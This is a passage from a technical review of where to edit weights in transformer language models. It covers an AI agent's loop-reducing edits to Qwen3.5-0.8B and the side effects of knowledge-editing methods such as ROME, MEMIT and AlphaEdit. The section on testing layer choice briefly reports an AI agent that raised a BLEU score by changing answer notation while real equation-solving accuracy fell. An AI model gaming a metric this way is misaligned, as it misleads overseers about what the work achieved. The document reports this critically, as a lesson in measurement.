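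| Search | Form of the edit | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one column | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | rank-one | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | rank-one | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The second search gained much less than the others, so choosing this matrix doesn't guarantee a good edit. (Takehi and colleagues' results were uneven too. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that they ran Astra once per budget, and that the run with 25 forward passes reached only 14.1%.)

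The first search produced the column-507 edit described earlier. Astra began by testing the unedited model, which answered 19 of 128 practice problems correctly and hit the token limit on 111. It then tested changes on 48 problems, limiting answers to 8,192 tokens to save time. The last three rows are controls that it ran later on the same problems.

| Change | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
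| Halve attention head 7 in layer 15 | 9 |
| Remove attention head 7 in layer 15 | 8 |
| Remove attention head 5 in layer 23 | 5 |
| Remove a repetition direction from feed-forward blocks in layers 16–19 | 8 |
| Switch off 24 hidden units sensitive to repetition | 10 |
| Switch off 10 hidden units that write words of reconsideration | 9 |
| Redirect column 40 in layer 23 | 1 |
| Subtract 0.5 `u` from column 507 in layer 23 | 18 |
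| Subtract `u` from column 507 | 20 |
| Subtract 2 `u` from column 507 | 18 |
| Control: switch off unit 507 | 4 |
| Control: add 0.5 `u` instead of subtracting it | 0 |
| Control: use a random direction of the same length | 10 |

Editing column 40, which is in the same matrix as column 507, did more harm than any of the attention changes, so the choice of column evidently mattered a lot.

Astra may also have dismissed good edits elsewhere. It only weakened or removed head 7, but in a separate search for a different task, reversing part of that head's output gave the largest gain in the study. The short token limit may also have made edits to the middle layers look worse than they were. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reproduced the edit to layers 15 and 19, and the edited model scored only 6.7% on MATH-500 at about 4,000 tokens but 52.1% at the full limit, so a trial at 8,192 tokens could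 easily underrate such an edit.

### How the column-507 edit works

The direction `u` here is not the loop direction from layers 15 and 19. Astra built it from the readout.

The final normalisation divides the residual stream `h` by its root-mean-square size, `RMS(h)`, and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. If we multiply the gains into the readout row for token `t` and call the result `r(t)`, then

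`score(t) = r(t) · h / RMS(h)`

Astra averaged `r(t)` over five words that express doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps"). It subtracted the average over eight words that tend to move an argument forward ("Therefore", "Thus", "So", "Now", "The", "First", "Next" and "Let"), and scaled the difference to length 1. Subtracting this `u` from column 507 changes the score of any token by

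`−a_507 (r(t) · u) / RMS(h)`

plus a small effect from the change in `RMS(h)`. When unit 507's activation `a_507` is positive, the doubt words lose ground on average to the progress words. When it is negative, they gain ground. Adding `u` reverses both effects, which fits the score of 0 out of 48 for that control.

Switching off unit 507 did not help, so its original output probably did not make the model loop. The edit seems to use the unit as a trigger, because the unit fires when lowering the doubt words is useful. The edit's success therefore does not show that the last block contained the fault, just as a successful ROME edit does not show where the model stored a fact.

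Most of the edit's benefit did not come from directly raising the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, which would make the model stop sooner. Astra tested this by removing from `u` the part that affects that marker. On 48 problems at the full token limit, the model solved 25 with the altered edit, 28 with the original edit, and 7 with no edit.

### How strong are the controls?

Astra tried six strengths at the full token limit:

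| Multiple of `u` subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 48 | 7 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 18 |

The difference between two of the edited results has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, or five problems. So the table shows that the edit works over a wide range of strengths, but not that a strength of 1 is better than 0.75.

The random direction provides only weak evidence. It was perpendicular to `u` and went into the same column, where it gave 10 correct answers against 20 for `u`. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

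`sqrt(0.208 × 0.792 / 48 + 0.417 × 0.583 / 48) = 0.092`

The difference is 20.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 39. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both runs used the same problems, so a paired test might be more precise, but Hu and colleagues report only the totals.

These figures account for chance differences between answers, but not between directions. Even if `u` were no better than a typical random direction, it would beat a single random one half the time. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, Astra would have had to compare `u` with 19 random directions and find that it beat them all.

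The edit almost certainly works. On 1,152 fresh practice problems, it raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. It corrected 377 wrong answers and made 19 right ones wrong, a net gain of 31.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.5. But all three controls changed column 507, and none moved the edit to another block, so they don't show whether the last block is better than the others.

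### Edits for other tasks were often in attention

Hu and colleagues also ran Astra on six other benchmarks with the small model and on all seven with the larger Qwen3.5-9B. If Astra generally tended to edit the last block's down-projection, we would expect it to do so in most of these searches too.

| Model and task | What the edit changed | Gain on the test | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, science questions (GPQA Diamond) | attention output projection, layer 15 | +4.42 | yes |
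| 0.8B, medicine (MedXpertQA) | 21 down-projection columns, layers 13–23 | +0.24 | no |
| 0.8B, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | attention output projection, layer 15 | +0.90 | no |
| 0.8B, following instructions (IFEval) | attention output projection, layer 15 | +36.72 | yes |
| 0.8B, science problems (SciBench) | attention output projections, layers 11, 15 and 23; one down-projection column, layer 16 | +17.11 | yes |
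| 0.8B, scientific coding (SciCode) | one down-projection column, layer 16; attention output projection, layer 23 | 0.00 | yes |
| 9B, maths | one down-projection column, layer 21 | −0.35 | no |
| 9B, science questions | attention output projection, layer 23 | +1.01 | no |
| 9B, medicine | query and gate projection, layer 19 | −1.11 | no |
| 9B, general knowledge | down-projection, layer 24 | −0.74 | no |
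| 9B, following instructions | one down-projection column, layer 16 | +1.85 | yes |
| 9B, science problems | six down-projection columns, layer 31 | +3.03 | yes |
| 9B, scientific coding | attention output projection, layer 23 | +1.54 | yes |

("No" means that Astra ended up submitting the original weights. The 9B model has 32 blocks, so layer 31 is its last.)

Seven of these 13 edits changed an attention output projection. Only two changed the last block's down-projection, and in the medicine edit that matrix held only nine of the 21 columns. With one exception, Astra edited only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, as the algebra would suggest.

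The most informative edit, the instruction-following one on the small model, changed an attention head. Astra derived a direction by comparing what head 7 in layer 15 adds to the residual stream late in a response with what it adds early on, then multiplied the head's output along that direction by −6. The instruction-following score rose by 36.72 points, more than in any of the maths searches. The edit also raised the MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 21.40%. Editing attention in layer 15 can therefore improve maths too, although the gain on MATH-500 was less than half that of the column-507 edit.

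### The same matrix with a different agent

*Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026) used a different agent and task. Claude Opus 5.5 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve it on problems such as calculating the melting temperature of a piece of DNA. The small model could run Python while solving them. Claude could call the small model up to ten times for each edit, and Sato kept an edit only if the edited model solved more of the 50 practice problems than the original.

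Sato describes the changed weights for the first four edits and tested each one on 50 new problems, three times per problem.

| Edit | Weights changed | Matrices changed | Correct out of 150 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,409 | last block's down-projection | 11 → 22 | 127 → 80 |
| 2 | 51,892,555 | both writing matrices in layers 12–23 | 11 → 14 | 127 → 69 |
| 3 | 616,799 | last block's down-projection | 11 → 22 | 126 → 87 |
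| 4 | 1,019 | last block's down-projection | 11 → 19 | 127 → 111 |

A column of this matrix has 1,024 entries, so the fourth edit probably changed a single column, as the column-507 edit did. The one edit that covered 24 matrices gained the least, but the counts are too small to conclude that broad edits are worse.

Sato suggests that Claude may have chosen this matrix because its output reaches the readout without passing through further blocks, which makes the effect on the next token easier to estimate. But Sato considers the question open because nobody has tested this explanation against the alternatives.

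### Predictable effects on token scores

The algebra supports Sato's suggestion. An agent can calculate how an edit to layer 23 will affect every token in the vocabulary from a single set of recorded activations, but for an edit to layer 15 it has to run the model to find out how the next eight blocks will alter the change.

Astra's third maths search shows how precise this can be. It chose an input pattern that responds with an average strength of 1 just before a late "Wait", and an output direction that lowers the score for "Wait". It removed any part of that direction that would affect digits, line breaks or the marker that ends the reasoning. Finally, it multiplied the direction by

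`RMS(h) / |u · r(Wait)| = 1.672`

This lowers the score for "Wait" by 1 on average at those positions, according to the score formula. At the study's sampling temperature of 0.6, the odds of "Wait" against an unaffected token drop to about a fifth of their previous value. The vector that does this is only about 1.3% as long as the residual stream.

This precision is more useful when an agent can run the model only a few times. Astra found the column-507 edit with its twelfth request. According to Barry, it took about eight hours and 28 forward passes to decide which columns to change in layers 15 and 19, and by how much. These are only two searches, and they used different prompts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

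AI models may also find the ends of a network easier to read than the middle. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling those in between. But Claude had no tools in that experiment, whereas the agents that edited Qwen could analyse any matrix in Python.

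An agent doesn't have to edit the last block, however. Astra found good edits in layers 15 and 19 despite the extra difficulty.

### Loops are partly a matter of word choice

A last-block edit can stop a reasoning loop because the loop depends on what the model writes next, not on a subject's name earlier in the prompt. If the model has finished a calculation but is about to write "Wait" again, lowering the score for "Wait" at that point may be enough to end the loop.

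The edit can also affect earlier layers, but only through the text the model generates. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different word can change what all 24 blocks compute. In one of Sato's examples, the original model put raw counts into an entropy formula and got −46.4. The edited model first converted the counts to probabilities and got the correct answer, 2. Claude had changed only the last block's down-projection. The edit doesn't need to contain any knowledge of entropy, since the original model also got the calculation right in some attempts.

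More often, the edits helped the model submit a final answer. In 64 pairs of responses, only the edited model's final answer was correct. The original model had computed the right value in 36 of these pairs but never submitted it, and the edited model corrected the calculation in 13. This pattern was even stronger on a melting-temperature problem. Over 100 paired attempts with ten different edits, the number of attempts in which Python printed the right value fell from 60 to 22, while correct final answers rose from 0 to 18.

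Editing the last block can stop loops, but so can edits elsewhere. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, which were concentrated in the first three layers. At the full token limit, these edits scored about 45.6% on MATH-500, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit to layers 15 and 19. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%. A scripted scan in *Tree-Ising* (2026) also selected layers 15 and 19, but its designers had already studied Astra's logs.

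### Neurons that regulate confidence

The last block may also have a special role in repeated text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden units in this block that have large down-projection columns but barely affect any token's score directly. The paper calls them entropy neurons and reports finding them in GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other models.

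These units work through the final normalisation. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 0) and the readout uses only the first entry. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 4), the stream becomes (3, 4), and its root-mean-square size rises from 2.12 to 3.54. The first entry after normalisation therefore falls from 1.41 to 0.85. Every score falls to 60% of its old value, so the tokens keep their order but the top token's probability drops.

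Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value, with the normalisation either free to change or held constant. For 100 random neurons, this had about the same effect on the model's predictions in both cases. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the normalisation was held constant. When the input contained repeated sequences, these six neurons lowered the model's confidence that the repetition would continue.

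An agent could exploit this mechanism to break a loop, and Sato cites it as a reason to investigate the layer-23 edits further. But the mechanism doesn't explain the column-507 edit, because entropy neurons write in directions that the readout maps to almost nothing, whereas Astra built `u` from the readout's rows. The third search also directly targeted the score for "Wait".

Some evidence suggests that lowering this model's confidence reduces looping. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated Takehi and colleagues' maths experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's solution included rescaling the final normalisation, which makes every prediction less confident. This change alone raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the full gain. However, Claude lowered confidence by editing the normalisation rather than an entropy neuron.

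### Rules against editing the output

Kundu's results also suggest a simpler explanation. All of Claude's maths edits acted at the output. They rescaled the normalisation and changed the scores for "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker. Edits made with 10, 25 and 50 forward passes reached 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1%.

Hu and colleagues' software blocked any change to the final normalisation, the token embeddings or the output layer, as well as edits that only multiplied a whole matrix by a constant. They wanted Astra to repair a specific fault, not make all its predictions sharper or flatter. That leaves the last block's down-projection as the final matrix an agent can edit before the readout, so an agent trying to lower the score for "Wait" as directly as possible would naturally choose it.

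Sato does not say whether the same restriction applied to Claude. None of the four listed edits changed the normalisation, embeddings or output layer, although Kundu found that the same agent went straight to the output of the same small model. This makes a similar restriction fairly plausible, but the task and instructions also differed, and either could have changed Claude's approach.

The restriction can't be the whole explanation, because it applied to all of Hu and colleagues' searches, including those that ended in layers 15 and 16. The restriction probably matters most when an agent has already decided that the problem is which word comes next. Astra reached that diagnosis in the maths searches and built all three edits from the readout rows of words such as "Wait". For instruction following, it traced the problem to an attention head and edited that head.

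### Does the pattern extend beyond one small model?

All seven edits were to Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose model card warns about loops. Only two agents made them, and the agents' habits may have influenced which matrix they chose. Astra's three searches on this model are therefore weaker evidence than three searches by different agents on different models would be.

The pattern mostly disappeared in Hu and colleagues' experiments with the larger 9B model, where only one of seven searches produced an edit to the last block's down-projection. That edit, for science problems, switched off five hidden units and doubled the output of a sixth, and it gained 3.03 points. In maths, the model already answered 97.70% of MATH-500 correctly, so there were few loops to fix. Astra's maths search led it to layer 21, but it decided to keep the original weights.

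## What are the side effects of editing each kind of layer?

An edit affects every input that uses the changed weights, so its side effects depend partly on what the matrix does. They also depend heavily on the editing method. Nearly all measurements of damage come from edits to down-projections in early or middle blocks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the matrix from the effect of the method.

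### What each matrix can disturb

| Edited weights | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection, early or middle block | the vector that the block adds, and the input of all later blocks | every token whose memory key overlaps the edit's input direction |
| Last block's down-projection | scores for the next token | every position whose memory key overlaps |
| Attention output projection | whatever the edited heads bring to a token, and the input of all later blocks | every token where those heads are active |
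| Value projection | what a token supplies to the heads that attend to it | every token that matches the edit |
| Query and key projections | how heads divide their attention | every text in which the match changes |
| Gate and up-projections | when hidden units fire | every token that matches the edit |
| Token embeddings | the token's starting vector | every occurrence of the token |

A rank-one edit to a down-projection adds the same vector at every token position, scaled by the leakage fraction derived earlier. Even in the last block, where attention can no longer carry that vector to other tokens, the edit affects every position with matching activations. For example, an edit that makes "Wait" less likely in a maths solution may also make it less likely in a story.

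An attention head can carry many kinds of information, so an edit to its output is hard to confine to one task. For example, the instruction-following edit to head 7 also improved the small Qwen model's maths score, but this side effect could as easily have been harmful.

Query and key edits always involve a trade-off because a head's attention weights add up to one. If a token receives 20% of a head's attention and an edit raises its score by 2, its share rises to 65% and every other token's share falls to 44% of its previous value. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, groups of four heads share their keys and values, so an edit to the key or value projection can affect four heads.

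Embedding edits are the least selective. One AI editor overwrote the vector for "Input" to make a small model translate into French, and the word then lost its usual starting vector in every text. In models that use one table for both the embeddings and the readout, such an edit also changes how likely the model is to write the word.

### Over-attention to the edited subject

ROME edits apply at the subject's name, whatever the rest of the sentence asks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured the resulting damage on 1,683 facts, editing one at a time. After moving the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, they used two tests that mention the tower:

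- **Relation test:** "The color of Eiffel Tower is" should not lead to "New York".
- **Distraction test:** the model reads "Eiffel Tower is located in New York" and then has to say where the Louvre is.

The table shows how often the true answer remained more likely than the one from the edit.

| Model | Ordinary locality test | Relation test | Distraction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4% | 79.7% | 62.0% |
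| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3% | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4% | 25.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 87.2% | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 82.2% | 29.4% | 52.2% |

The ordinary locality test barely detects the problem because its prompts never mention the edited subject. After an edit with ROME, GPT-J preferred the wrong answer in more than half of the cases on both of the other tests.

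Part of the cause is that later attention heads attend too much to the edited name. When Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other. This is stronger evidence than the measurements by Holmov and colleagues, which could not distinguish excessive attention from a stronger signal in the edited vector.

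They then added a penalty to the search for ROME's memory value. It applies to any head whose attention to the subject exceeds the highest attention any head in that layer gave it before the edit. In GPT-J, the relation score rose from 11.9% to 27.8% and the distraction score from 30.4% to 49.4%, while generalisation fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. The relation score was still far below the unedited model's, so excessive attention is probably not the only cause.

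Methods that add separate modules or train another network to produce the edit failed in a similar way, so the problem is not specific to ROME's formula. Editing the last block's down-projection should avoid the problem, because no attention layer comes after it.

### Facts that should change but don't

If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such implied changes ripple effects. The paper introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them.

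An edit can therefore change unrelated answers while failing to update related ones. For example, the model may give "Paris" as the tower's colour but still name English as the local language. This can happen because the search for the memory value does not directly reward consistent answers about the tower.

When one fact is edited, it is not always clear which other facts should change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the winner of a 1998 basketball award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller, which leaves open whether the model should also believe that Miller played for Jordan's team. Benchmark designers have to decide such questions before they can score an edit.

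When an edit doesn't carry over to related facts, the cause is probably the method and the depth of the edit more than the down-projection itself, since editing at two depths helped with the multi-hop questions described earlier.

### Distorted representations in a toy world

To make the consequences of an edit unambiguous, Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world with 2,048 entities arranged in three separate circles. Each fact names an entity's neighbour one to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The model learned over 93% of the facts in each circle, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

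They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. The table shows the average change in accuracy on facts that the edit was supposed to preserve.

| Distance between the old and new neighbour | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.9 points |
| 2 steps | −66.7 points |
| 3 steps | −75.5 points |
| 4 steps | −75.4 points |

Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points. The rings broke up as accuracy fell, which the researchers call representation shattering. They measured it as

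`||D_edited - D_original|| / ||D_original||`

where each `D` lists the distances between all pairs of entity vectors. Across edits, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss.

Larger edits might separately cause both the distortion and the errors, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other. The losses are probably smaller in large models, where a single ROME edit leaves most other facts intact, but the pattern seems to be the same. When MEMIT was used to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B, the ring of month vectors became more distorted as the statements moved further from the truth, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

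### Norm growth and collapse

Repeated edits cause a different problem. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an update `Δ` has no particular relation to `W`, then

`||W + Δ||^2 ≈ ||W||^2 + ||Δ||^2`

so the norm grows with each update.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in 100 batches. The norms of the edited down-projections doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. By the formula above, 100 unrelated updates would produce tenfold growth only if each were about as large as the original matrix. The MEMIT updates must therefore have been at least that large or have tended to point in the same direction.

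Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which reduce the relative contribution of other blocks. The researchers calculated each block's share of the summed norms of all attention and feed-forward outputs. The share of the feed-forward block in layer 8 rose from about 1% before editing to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited blocks together supplied 85%, so the model could hardly use what the other blocks computed.

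Gupta and colleagues call this norm growth "importance hacking" and argue that it is how the edits succeed. But when they limited it, edit success after 10,000 MEMIT edits rose from 49.7% to 85.7%. Norm growth may help an individual edit override an old fact, but it is not necessary for retaining many edits.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes how norm growth reinforces itself. The paper counters this by tying the norm of each new memory value to a reference from the original model, which considerably increases the number of edits a model can take. Because the reference is fixed, it may not suit edits that vary widely in difficulty.

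### Protecting old keys with AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent damage by restricting which inputs an edit can affect. It starts with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, stored as the columns of `K0`.

1. Find the eigenvectors of `K0 K0^T`. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that no sampled key uses.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01, as the columns of `U`.
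3. Form the projection `P = U U^T`, which removes the part of a vector that lies in the directions the sampled keys use.
4. Calculate the update

`Δ = R K1^T P (Kp K​p^T P + K1 K1^T P + I)^-1`

As in MEMIT, `K1` contains the new keys and `R` contains the desired changes. `Kp` contains the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix `I` comes from a penalty on large updates.

For example, suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so only the third direction is free. For a new key (2, 0, 3) and no earlier edits, the update has the input direction (0, 0, 0.3). The new key gets 0.3 × 3 = 90% of the intended change, and both preserved keys get none. But a key that the sample missed, such as (0, 1, 3), also gets 90% of the change.

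The guarantee is therefore limited. It covers only the sampled keys, not every fact in the model, and with 100,000 keys there may be no direction that all of them avoid, so the method treats rarely used directions as free to edit. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, locality on CounterFact was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and tried newer models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where edit success was 99.8% and locality fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, edit success was only 45.3%. They suspect the cause is an extra normalisation that Gemma-2 applies to the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. If so, the down-projection's main algebraic advantage doesn't fully hold in that architecture.

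The method also failed on Phi-3, which they tentatively attribute to the model's combined gate and up-projections. That explanation is doubtful, because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance, which suggests a problem with the test.

### Other ways to limit the damage

#### Penalising large changes

ENCORE, the method from Gupta and colleagues, adds a penalty on `||W' - W||^2` to MEMIT's objective. In the solution, this simply adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the part that MEMIT inverts:

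`Δ = R K1^T (λ_p K0 K0^T + K1 K1^T + λ_n I)^-1`

ENCORE also stops the search for a memory value as soon as the new answer is the most likely one in every context the search uses. Ordinary searches continue much further. Before editing, Llama-3-8B gave facts it knew an average probability of 49%. After a single edit, it gave the edited fact an average probability of 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET. Stopping early reduced editing time by 39% to 76%.

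After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, Llama-3-8B kept roughly the same average score on six general language tasks, but its locality was only 60.1%. A model can therefore retain its general abilities while confusing many neighbouring facts.

#### Rotating the matrix

MOSE, the rotation method described earlier, multiplies the down-projection by an orthogonal matrix `Q`, giving `W' = QW`. Rotation doesn't change the length of any output, so the matrix's norm stays exactly the same no matter how many edits are made. The condition number also stays the same. This is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest nonzero singular value, and it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs.

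The drawback is that `Q` acts on all outputs, so the fit has to keep old outputs close to their original values. `Q` also can't produce a memory value longer than the original output. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE retained 95.7% of the models' general abilities. But MOSE also picks layers separately for each fact, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to the rotation.

#### Rescaling each edit

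UltraEdit and RLEdit standardise each edit's input activations and gradients, using means and standard deviations that they update as edits arrive. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both methods for 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Performance collapsed when they removed the standardisation. With it, earlier edits made later ones work better by improving these statistics.

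Ma and colleagues prove that combining this kind of standardisation with a penalty on large updates limits the size of updates and makes them interfere less and less with each other. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients stabilises over time, which their measurements support. But both methods scored low on a larger Qwen model, so a method that still works after 20,000 edits on one model may not work well on another.

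#### Giving edits their own keys

The methods above limit an edit's effect on other keys, but the model's own keys may be poorly suited to editing. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared keys in Llama-2 after whitening. Rewording a subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally lowered the similarity to the original key from 1 to below 0.4. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text in front lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. Yet different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, could have overlapping keys.

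No choice of update fully solves this, because an edit that responds to every version of a name will tend to respond to other names too. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a small adapter that moves different wordings of a subject towards one key, with a gate that keeps the adapter inactive on other tokens. Success on reworded or lengthened prompts rose by up to 66.4 points, and locality changed by less than 1.6 points. However, the adapter has to stay in the model as an extra module.

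### How many edits can a model take?

These are results on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B, which scored 89.5% on locality before editing in the study by Suresh and Hariharan.

| Method | Edits | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 90.2% | 82.6% | 78.3% | Xu and colleagues |
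| MOSE | 4,000 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 89.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 82.2% | 78.4% | 70.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | Gupta and colleagues |

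A few thousand edits seem feasible with current methods, but the exact limit is unclear. The two results for AlphaEdit at 5,000 edits differ by 33 points, possibly because of different batch sizes (100 and 10 facts) or scoring rules.

The drop to about 49% at 5,000 edits is also suspicious. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored close to 50% at that point, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. We wouldn't expect further editing to restore thousands of lost facts, so a fault in the 5,000-edit runs is at least as plausible as a real limit. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was genuine.

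The evidence of damage to other abilities is more convincing because performance was measured after every 1,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became much worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a sharp decline after about 5,000 edits.

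### Success under realistic generation

Most of the success rates above come from comparing the probabilities of two answers. Other common tests use teacher forcing, which puts the correct answer into the input and checks the model's prediction for each answer token in a single pass. Even if the model gets the first token wrong, it sees the correct first token when predicting the second.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead asked edited models ordinary questions and let them write their own answers. Averaged over six methods, only 38.5% of single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. They then changed the test one part at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

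| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| No cut at the correct answer's length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change did the most harm. Edited models often wrote the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, did worst, so the problem does not seem specific to down-projection edits. Editing may not cause all of the rambling, because unedited base models often fail to stop cleanly too.

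Repeated editing made the results much worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but its locality scores were between 0.4% and 20.4%.

Down-projection edits don't always cause these failures. Models in the 460-location study also had to write out their answers, and training a single down-projection still worked well. But the training went over every fact repeatedly, so the study doesn't show what happens when corrections arrive one at a time and earlier ones are no longer available.

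### Would another matrix suffer less?

Much of the damage comes from the editing method, since some methods badly degrade the model and others don't, even when they edit the same down-projection. For example, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the layer that ROME edits degraded the model immediately unless the researchers limited the size of the weight change.

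Norm growth also occurs in matrices other than down-projections. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, found that the norms of attention and feed-forward matrices in Llama-2-7B all grew during ordinary further training, without harming the model. They suggest that growth does little damage when all the matrices grow together. If that is right, repeatedly editing a single attention output projection should eventually cause the same imbalance as repeatedly editing a down-projection.

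The same problem occurs when the edits are near the end of the model. The same study made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with MEND, which trains a separate network to produce weight changes and edits the last three blocks. The norms of the edited matrices still grew, and the model's general abilities declined.

None of these studies compared over-attention, ripple effects or collapse after equally successful edits to a down-projection and an attention output projection in the same block. The matrix comparisons described earlier don't provide this evidence either. Down-projection edits have a long list of known side effects partly because researchers have studied them so often.

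## How can you test whether a layer is the right one for a given edit?

An edit that works in one layer may work just as well in others, so testing a layer means comparing it with alternatives. The column-507 edit, for example, beat its controls, but all the controls changed the same column. A fair comparison takes several steps, and including them has sometimes changed a study's conclusion.

### State the goal and measure it directly

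The right test depends on whether the edit overrides a fact, erases it or shifts a tendency. For an override, you can check whether the edited model gives the new answer to reworded questions. For an erasure, you can retrain the model and see whether the fact comes back. For a tendency such as looping, you can count how often it occurs in text the model generates.

A convenient score can be misleading. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to raise its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols an answer shares with a reference answer. In three runs, the agent raised the score on second-order equations by 24% to 32% on new problems. But the edited models solved 76% to 83% of those equations, compared with 81% before editing. The edits had changed the notation, for instance by putting braces around subscripts as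 the reference answers did.

The three edits were in very different places: the down-projections of layers 15 and 19, two rows of the embedding table, and the last block's down-projection. None of them made the model better at solving equations, although all three would look like good places to improve its maths if judged by BLEU.

### Include candidates with no special claim

The first step is to list the candidate matrices before looking at any results. A reasonable list includes both matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, at several depths, including the last block. Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing is a poor way to shorten the list.

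The list should also include a few random locations, edited with the best available method. In Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment, the chosen attention heads outperformed random sets with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ under the weaker editing method, but many of those random sets did as well as the chosen heads under the better one.

### Match the size, then vary the strength

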